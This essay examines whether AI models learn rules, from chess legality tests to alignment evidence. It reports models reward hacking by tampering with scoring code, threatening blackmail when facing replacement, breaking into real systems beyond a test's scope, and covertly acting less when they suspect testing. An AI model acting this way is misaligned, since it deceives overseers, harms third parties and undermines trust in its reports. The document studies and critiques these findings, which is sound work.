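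*Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of such misreading. The researchers asked six models to evaluate chess positions and to decline if a position was illegal, for example because White had two kings. Of 500 illegal positions, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0%, GPT-5.1 90.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.2% and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%. Gemini was the only one of the six that reasoned before answering.

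A high rejection rate is good evidence only if the model also accepts legal positions. The researchers rotated 500 legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which leaves them legal. In total, the six models declined to evaluate the original positions 355 times and the rotated ones 1,367 times, nearly always giving illegality as the reason. In 818 cases, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although each side had exactly one. The models appear to know that a side cannot have two kings but to have miscounted the kings.

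Anyone who excuses the illegal moves as slips has to show that they meet the test for a slip, which requires, among other things, that most of them disappear when the board is easier to read. Pleiss and colleagues supplied every position in the same notation, so we can't tell from their results whether that would happen.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) varied how much of the board models had to work out. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 chose a legal move 82.5% of the time when given the position, but only 44.6% of the time when it had to reconstruct the board from the moves played so far. In the second case, its illegal moves tended to come in longer games. OpenAI's o3 fell from 98.0% to 86.9%. Difficulty keeping track of the board therefore causes some illegal moves, separately from any difficulty with the rules.

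But it can't explain another of their results. When they asked DeepSeek-R1 to name the piece on a given square and list its legal moves, 99.2% of the moves it listed were legal, and it listed 98.4% of the legal moves available. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.5% and 96.7% on the same task, yet when asked to choose a move, it chose a legal one only 85.5% of the time. Both tasks used positions from the same games in the same notation. A request for a good move directs a model to winning rather than to the rules, and it may never check that the move it picks is legal. Some of the failures may also have been badly formatted or unfinished answers. When the researchers included a list of the legal moves, both models chose from it at least 99.4% of the time.

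### Legal moves without a stated rule

Some networks trained on chess usually follow the rules but can't state them. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a network with 25 million weights, only on pairs of a position and its best move. KinGPT can't state a rule or answer a question about one, but after training on 13.3 million puzzle positions, it gave legal moves in 98.5% of test positions from new puzzles.

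A version trained only on games between chess engines gave legal moves in 28.3% of the same puzzles. Tang concludes that the kind of position in the training data largely determines whether such a network makes legal moves. The comparison doesn't isolate that factor, because the second version also had about 1/240 as many positions and a twentieth as much training. The first version's high score doesn't show that it has learned the rule, because its test puzzles came from the same collection as its training puzzles. Nobody has reported how it does on random arrangements.

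Tang also paired RedPajama, a general model with 3 billion weights, with a program that checks each move. Alone, RedPajama produced a legal move 19.3% of the time. With ten attempts, it produced at least one legal move 50.8% of the time, and adding the checker's feedback raised this to 95.3%. The feedback included a list of the legal moves, so the program supplied the rule and the model only had to copy a move from the list.

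A model that accurately answers questions about which chess moves are legal may still choose illegal ones. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to a chess network and trained it to answer questions about the legal moves, captures and checks in a position. It answered with 99.0% accuracy, but when they then taught it to recommend and explain moves, it recommended some illegal ones at first.

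### Potemkin understanding

Outside chess, too, a model can state a rule and then break it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) report in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a verse in it, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme. They named this failure after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

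Their argument concerns why exams work for people. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a *keystone* if no person could answer all of them correctly and still misunderstand the concept. In their notation, *f*\* is the correct interpretation, which sorts every relevant text into valid and invalid uses of the concept. A set *S* is a keystone if every interpretation *f* that a person might have satisfies:

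if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

The keystone *S* must be as small as possible. A model has Potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on the keystone but not everywhere. Exams written for people are valid tests of a model if the model can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. When testing people, an examiner can ignore the quus-like functions that no person would adopt, which limits Kripke's problem in practice. For a language model, we don't know which of these functions we can ignore.

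To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples, which is a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. The failure rate was 0.40 for both writing and editing.

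The main weakness is that nobody measured how often people fail these tasks after giving a correct definition. Mancoridis and colleagues judge that people who understood the concepts would not make such errors, and they give examples. In a critical forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, the writer regrets the missing comparison but doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time. That doubt seems plausible for rhyme but less so for other concepts. Many people can explain that a Shakespearean sonnet is in iambic pentameter but can't write one, and even experts may disagree about whether a stranger's Reddit post shows a particular bias.

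A definition may therefore be a poor keystone even for people. The researchers added correctly classified examples to the keystone, but this improved results only modestly. They counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly, a test that a system with 95% accuracy would pass only 60% of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. GPT-4o seems to use a concept differently from one task to the next. DeepSeek-R1's answers were consistent, but it still had a classification failure rate of 0.47. A different rule applied consistently would explain this better than a patchwork of heuristics, though the failures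 may also just reflect differences from the judgments of the people who labelled the examples. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used chess to distinguish stating a rule from applying it in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). He imagined a clever player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. He knows *that* the maxims are true but not *how* to use them.

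Ryle argued that knowing more statements could not close the gap between stating a rule and following it. Suppose that acting intelligently always required first considering a suitable proposition and then applying it. People can do that well or badly, since they may pick an irrelevant proposition or fail to see what it implies for the case at hand. If doing it well required considering a second proposition, doing that well would require a third, and so on, and nobody could ever act. So at some point a person must apply a rule correctly without consulting another one. Wittgenstein made the closely related point that an interpretation only adds more words.

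The rule against leaving one's king in check does not specify which pieces attack the king in a given position. A teacher can tell the pupil to look along every line from the king, but the pupil still has to see what is there. Similarly, the Qwen model with the full rule for addition in its prompt still wrote the wrong carry about half the time.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle described a boy who learns chess by watching others and never hears the rules. Ryle would say the boy knows how to play if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one. A boy who could only recite the rules would not know how to play. By this standard, KinGPT does fairly well on puzzles, although it cannot protest an opponent's illegal move. A model that recites the rules but breaks them in half of its positions does not know how to play in positions of that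 kind.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. The boy knows that a certain way of moving the pieces is a way to play chess, and he can act on this knowledge without first considering it. If they are right, the regress never starts. But they also required him to grasp the fact in a practical way, tied to what he can do, so reciting the rule isn't sufficient on their view either. On both views, a system's explicit knowledge of a rule guides its behaviour only if it can also apply the rule, and reciting the rule is not evidence that it can.

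### Checking each move in writing

A model that reasons in writing can replace one hard application of the rules with several easier steps. It can write down which piece stands on the starting square, whether that piece can reach the target square, and which opposing pieces would attack its king after the move. Each step still requires the model to apply a rule or concept without further instruction, but it can reject a move that fails any of them.

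This may be why GPT-5's illegal moves in random arrangements fell from 65.0% to 12.4% with moderate reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues leave analysis of the written reasoning to future work, so we don't know whether GPT-5 checked its moves against the rules or improved in some other way. They suspect that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have memorised, because the relative improvement per token was smallest in the random positions. This is weak evidence, since a random position takes more reading and may need more steps. The model also made no illegal moves in positions missing from the database, which is easier to explain if it can apply the rules.

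Newer models that reason at length play well. In October 2026 Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol from full games at high reasoning settings, on a scale where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. In 1,000 positions from human games, the two models' first choices avoided serious mistakes 89.0% and 86.8% of the time. An illegal move presumably counts as a mistake, so at most 11% and 13% of their choices were illegal, and probably far fewer. These results don't cover random arrangements, but given them, we can't safely assume that the 52% and 72% from early 2026 are typical of current models that reason at length.

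Good play after written reasoning doesn't prove that the model used the reasoning. Tang cites experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues in which models did as well or better when incorrect or incoherent text replaced their intermediate reasoning. The test suggested for written carries in addition would also work here. Suppose a chess model writes that a rook gives check and then moves its king. Researchers could change the written sentence to "the rook does not give check." If the model then makes a move that ignores the check, the written step was guiding its choice. If it identifies the error and still moves the king, it has another way to detect the check, which would be better evidence that it knows the rule.

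## Trained goals and written rules of conduct: what a claim of alignment must show

The chess models broke rules in a game they were evidently trying to play well. A system can also skilfully pursue a goal its developers never wanted. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as the problem of ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. A claim of alignment therefore concerns what a system is trying to do as well as what it can do.

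### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to play it from the pixels on the screen. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network acts and a training program strengthens whatever behaviour tends to bring reward. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which also ended the level. The levels varied too much for the network to memorise a route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

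The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the player could reach. The network still completed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the network's skills generalised to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

An ordinary score can hide the problem. In a later experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels when the coin's position was random. The agent did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, since a player heading right often runs into it by accident. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at staying alive.

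When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the network went for the coin much more often in the test, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. A maze game needed more variety. The network had learned to find cheese in the top right corner, and when the researchers widened the area where the cheese could appear, it kept using the location as a guide until the area was quite large. No one could have predicted from the CoinRun result how much variety the maze would need.

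### Two goals with the same reward

On every original training level, a network that headed for the coin would have earned the same reward as one that headed to the right, so the rewards could not favour either goal. Similarly, the Julian and Gregorian leap-year rules agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, so those years cannot favour either rule.

We can write this as a comparison of odds:

odds after training levels = odds before × P(behaviour | seeks coin) / P(behaviour | heads right)

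If both goals predict the same behaviour on a level, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many such levels we watch. A single level with the coin in the middle does change the odds, because the two goals predict different behaviour there.

Langosco and colleagues use a similar calculation to define goal misgeneralisation. They compare how well a network's behaviour in the new environment is predicted by treating it as an agent pursuing some reward and by treating it as a device with no goal. If the agent explanation predicts better but the network earns little of the intended reward, the network is competently pursuing something else. A network that just kept bumping into walls would not meet this definition. They consider competent failures potentially more dangerous because an agent can use its skills to reach very bad outcomes.

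Something other than the rewards must have tipped the network towards heading right. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring more frequent feedback. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a mathematical result that makes the point about simplicity more precise. In an idealised form of learning from *n* examples, each candidate solution has an approximate cost, and learning favours the lowest:

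cost ≈ nL + λ log n

Here *L* is the solution's average error and *λ* measures its complexity. When two solutions have the same error, as the two CoinRun goals did, the formula always favors the simpler one. It can also favor a simpler solution that is slightly wrong. Suppose the correct rule has a *λ* that is 10 higher but reduces the average error by 0.001, because it handles a rare exception. The formula favors the correct rule only after about 117,000 examples, or about 1.4 million if the exception is ten times rarer. Real training need not follow this formula closely, but the formula explains how a network could learn a rule without its exception even when the data contain the exception.

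In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When the researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the network chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the developers wanted the network to seek lines rather than yellow things, and its training would have been identical in either case.

Such a network may also not have a single goal. The CoinRun network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The part that chose actions moved the agent in one direction, while the part that estimated reward responded to a location.

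### Putting the rule in writing

Developers of language models can state what they want in words. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns from examples of reasoning that applies the company's written safety policy. The developers leave the policy out of the prompt, so the model has to recall it. They then use reinforcement learning, with a grader that can consult the policy. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution relies more on the model's judgement. It gives reasons for the conduct the company wants and includes only a short list of absolute prohibitions.

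A sentence such as "collect the coin wherever it is" covers cases that no training level contained. It also helps that a language model, unlike the CoinRun network, has already learned a great deal about what such sentences mean. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that today's models need human concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives. But he adds that a system can know what these concepts mean without being motivated by them.

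Writing a rule down doesn't put it into a model's weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that deliberative alignment and similar methods still work by changing the training data, so they shape the model's internal structure only indirectly. A model that follows the written rule and a model that has learned what graders tend to approve would earn the same reward wherever the graders judge correctly.

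Written rules can nevertheless have a large effect. Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained OpenAI's o3 on principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training carried over to new situations much better than the CoinRun network's did when the coin moved. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks nobody is testing it.

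Models have more trouble when rules conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models scenarios that forced them to favor one principle over another. The models' responses differed significantly in over 70,000 scenarios. Large differences were a good sign that the written rules contradicted one another or could be read in several ways. In those cases it would be unfair to say that a model had failed to learn the rule, because the developers had not settled what the rule required.

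### Knowing, being guided and continuing

When a company says that a model has learned its rules of conduct, it may mean that the model knows them, that they guide what the model does, or that the model will keep following them in untested conditions. Each claim needs different evidence.

To show that a model knows a rule, testers can ask it to state the rule and apply it to unfamiliar cases, including ones that only look like violations. Reciting the rule isn't enough, since some models have defined a rhyme scheme and then failed to use it.

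A model can know a rule without being guided by it. Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), describe models that cheated on programming and research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that scored them. When asked, the models showed that they knew users did not want this, and disavowed cheating. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put models into fictional companies that planned to replace them. Some models threatened to expose an executive's affair, even though they had acknowledged in their reasoning that this was unethical. Explicit instructions not to do such things made the threats less common but did not stop them. The scenarios were contrived, so we can't infer from them how often a model would do this in ordinary use, but they do show that a model can state an objection to an action and still take it.

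Real incidents are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that believed what it was told could break into a real system without abandoning the rule against doing so, because its mistake would be about its situation, like a chess model's mistake about where a bishop stands.

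That excuse is weaker for a fifth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In all five incidents, the testers had switched off the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, so the tests show what the models' training did without them.

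Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. If a model concludes that a target is simulated because that conclusion lets it finish the task, we can't treat its error as an honest mistake. Testers could distinguish motivated reasoning from an honest mistake by giving the model increasingly clear evidence that the target is real. A model that was only misinformed should stop when the evidence becomes clear, whereas one that was reasoning its way around the rule might find another excuse to continue.

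Testers can check more directly whether a rule guides an assistant by changing the rule. Suppose an assistant's prompt requires it to ask before spending more than £100, and the developers lower the limit to £50. If the rule guides the assistant, it should start asking about purchases between £50 and £100 and treat other purchases as before. If a model learned the rule in training, developers could train the model further on the revised text alone, without any examples of the new behaviour. This is the revision test for tacit knowledge, and passing it would be much better evidence that the rule guides the system than a long record of obeying a rule that never changed.

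Even a model that passes a test may be guided by the rule only under the test's conditions. The claim that the rule will also guide it under other conditions matters most for safety and is the hardest to support with tests.

### No failures in 10,000 tests

Suppose a model breaks a rule with probability *p* each time it is used. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

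p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 tests, the bound is about 0.03%. If the true failure rate were higher, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The table shows what the bound allows for a model that people use 100 million times a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
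| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The true number of failures could be far lower, or even zero. But the perfect record alone doesn't justify saying so.

The bound also applies only to cases like those in the tests. If a model always breaks the rule in a situation that comes up once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 ordinary uses has about a 90% chance of missing that situation. At 100 million uses a day, the model would still break the rule 1,000 times a day. Testing the situation directly is far more efficient. If developers repaired the model and then saw no failures in 3,000 tests of that situation, the bound on failures there would fall to about one a day. But they can run these tests only if they have thought of the situation or found it through an adversarial search like the one against KataGo.

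Failures that testers overlook weaken the bound too. If a reviewer or monitoring program catches only a share *d* of the failures, the bound rises to roughly 3/(*nd*). With 10,000 tests and a monitor that catches half the failures, the bound is about 0.06%.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how hard it can be to count failures. The company says it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

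A failure rate depends heavily on which cases we count. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so this isn't a useful failure rate. In the British test, where the model had the opportunity and its task was to hack, the rate was 9 in 43, or 21%. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. Neither figure estimates how often a released model with its safeguards on would do the same.

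The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests. The experiments on covert actions suggest that this assumption can fail. If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, it could pass any number of them without lowering the bound on its failures in use.

### Rules without agreed answers

Someone testing addition always knows the right answer, so an error is easy to identify even when its cause isn't. Rules of conduct often don't determine the right answer. In *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, Seo and Thorson retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr. Before a dinner party, Kerr told her sons to stay out of the living room, leave the guest towels alone and keep their bicycles off the front steps. The boys ate the daisies in her centrepiece, which none of her rules forbade.

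The boys followed the wording of the rules but plainly violated their purpose. A longer list would have saved the daisies, but not whatever the boys tried next. Seo and Thorson argue that rules such as "avoid being violent when possible" are useful in new situations partly because they leave key terms open. Somebody still has to decide whether shouting at or restraining a person counts as violence.

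People usually settle such questions by appealing to how others apply the rule, as on the community view of correctness that Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. Seo and Thorson argue that for ethical rules there may be no single community whose judgement everyone accepts. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya (2024), in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment*, are more hopeful. They use Wittgenstein's later work to ask what makes people apply rules in the same way, and argue that developers should control for these influences when they choose training data and write fixed restrictions. That could help a model learn how a particular group applies a rule, but developers would still need some other way to choose between groups that disagree.

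Some agreement may also be hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied 317 million judgements about 2.8 million texts, including short stories, jokes, patents, mathematical answers and computer code. For each of 42 tasks, such as predicting which papers win prizes, they compared three ways of predicting people's judgements. The first used only checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added written criteria for a language model to apply. For the third, they trained a model directly on the texts and the judgements.

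In every field, the directly trained model could predict judgements that the written criteria missed. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The gap tended to be wider in fields where more people took part in judging.

The gaps remained after the researchers corrected for relevant criteria they may have failed to find. They tried to estimate how much the missing criteria would improve prediction, using a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet caught. The larger the share of new criteria in the latest round of searching, the more probably remain to be found. For example, if the last round improved prediction by 1 percentage point and 20% of its proposals were new, the estimated remaining improvement is 1 × 0.2/0.8, or 0.25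 percentage points, plus an allowance for rare criteria that would improve prediction a lot.

Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the gap consists of tacit knowledge, and their data concern creative and professional work, so we can't infer from them how much of good conduct a written policy leaves out. People's preferences can also be prejudiced or mistaken, and a model that predicts them better is not necessarily a better judge. Still, the more weight they gave to written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference their models lost, while the reverse did not happen. A model that learns conduct mainly from a checklist might similarly get better at the listed items while losing some of what people would recognise as good behaviour.

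Before counting errors, testers therefore need to separate cases where nearly everyone agrees about the right conduct from cases where careful people disagree. Nearly everyone agrees about blackmail, so a model that commits it has failed as clearly as one that gets a sum wrong. In a disputed case, a single "correct" label only measures how closely the model matches whoever wrote the label. Testers can still check whether the model treats similar cases alike, recognizes that the question is disputed, and asks someone before doing anything irreversible. A claim of alignment can cover both kinds of case, but whoever makes it should state who set the standard for the disputed ones.

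### A company's claim and its reviewers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to be able to do much in secret, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to cause great harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The report separately considers the possibility that a model behaves well in general but badly in particular contexts, which is similar to a network failing edge cases. It claims only that the expected harm from this is low, partly because other safeguards are likely to limit the damage.

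The evidence against pervasive misalignment includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, details of how the company trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Its combined strength depends on whether the different kinds of evidence can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three checks would miss a misaligned model one time in five. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 125, but if a model can pass all of them by recognising tests, the chance stays close to one in five. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

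Outside reviewers have examined two versions of this claim. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR was more confident in its conclusion about the risk because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

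According to Anthropic, an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to a real system that January, which the company discovered only in August. The incident happened during a test, not in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote. But it shows that "no known incidents" can be weaker evidence than it sounds.

By August the company had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", a change it attributed to the recent security incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far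 from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So the reviewers accepted the conclusion but not much of the reason for it. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do serious harm in secret, whatever their goals, then their safety is little indication of whether they have learned the rules, and it will not last as they become more capable. It would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that they are aligned.

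Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the problem extends beyond any one review. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. Financial auditors can rely on shared accounting standards, but nobody has yet agreed on what evidence of alignment a company should record.

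### When occasional errors are tolerable

Carlsmith argues that safety doesn't require an AI system to have exactly the right values. A very powerful system that pursued its own long-term plans for the world would need nearly perfect values, because small flaws could have enormous effects. But developers can aim instead for systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue. Such a system could be safe even if it rejected them for strange reasons or through a tangle of heuristics, as long as it did so on every dangerous input it actually met. He compares it to an image classifier that makes mistakes no person would make but is reliable enough to use.

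A failure on an edge case does not necessarily refute a claim of alignment. We let people drive even though they sometimes break the speed limit, and an assistant that occasionally uses the wrong tone is not dangerous for that reason. A company could also limit what an imperfect model can do, monitor it, and require a person to approve irreversible actions.

A company that tolerates some failures still has to know how bad they can be, and it can't learn that from an average failure rate. If a model fails 30,000 times a day and a monitor catches 99% of the failures, 300 still get through. That may be acceptable if the worst of them wastes an hour of someone's time, but not if one of them could disable a hospital's computers. The company also has to allow for many failures at once, because every copy of a model has the same weights, and an unusual event that makes one copy misbehave may affect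 thousands of others on the same day.

The monitor also needs testing on edge cases. If it is another model with similar training, it may overlook the cases the first model gets wrong. In its own report, Anthropic is less confident here, calling catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

Carlsmith accepts much of this. He thinks strange motives make a system's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and that developers may have to get some safety-critical situations right the first time. He also thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, though it might work. His argument is strongest for systems of intermediate ability whose mistakes people can still notice and undo. Developers of those systems need not settle whether the model has exactly the intended rule if they can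 show that its failures are limited in severity and that someone will catch them in time.
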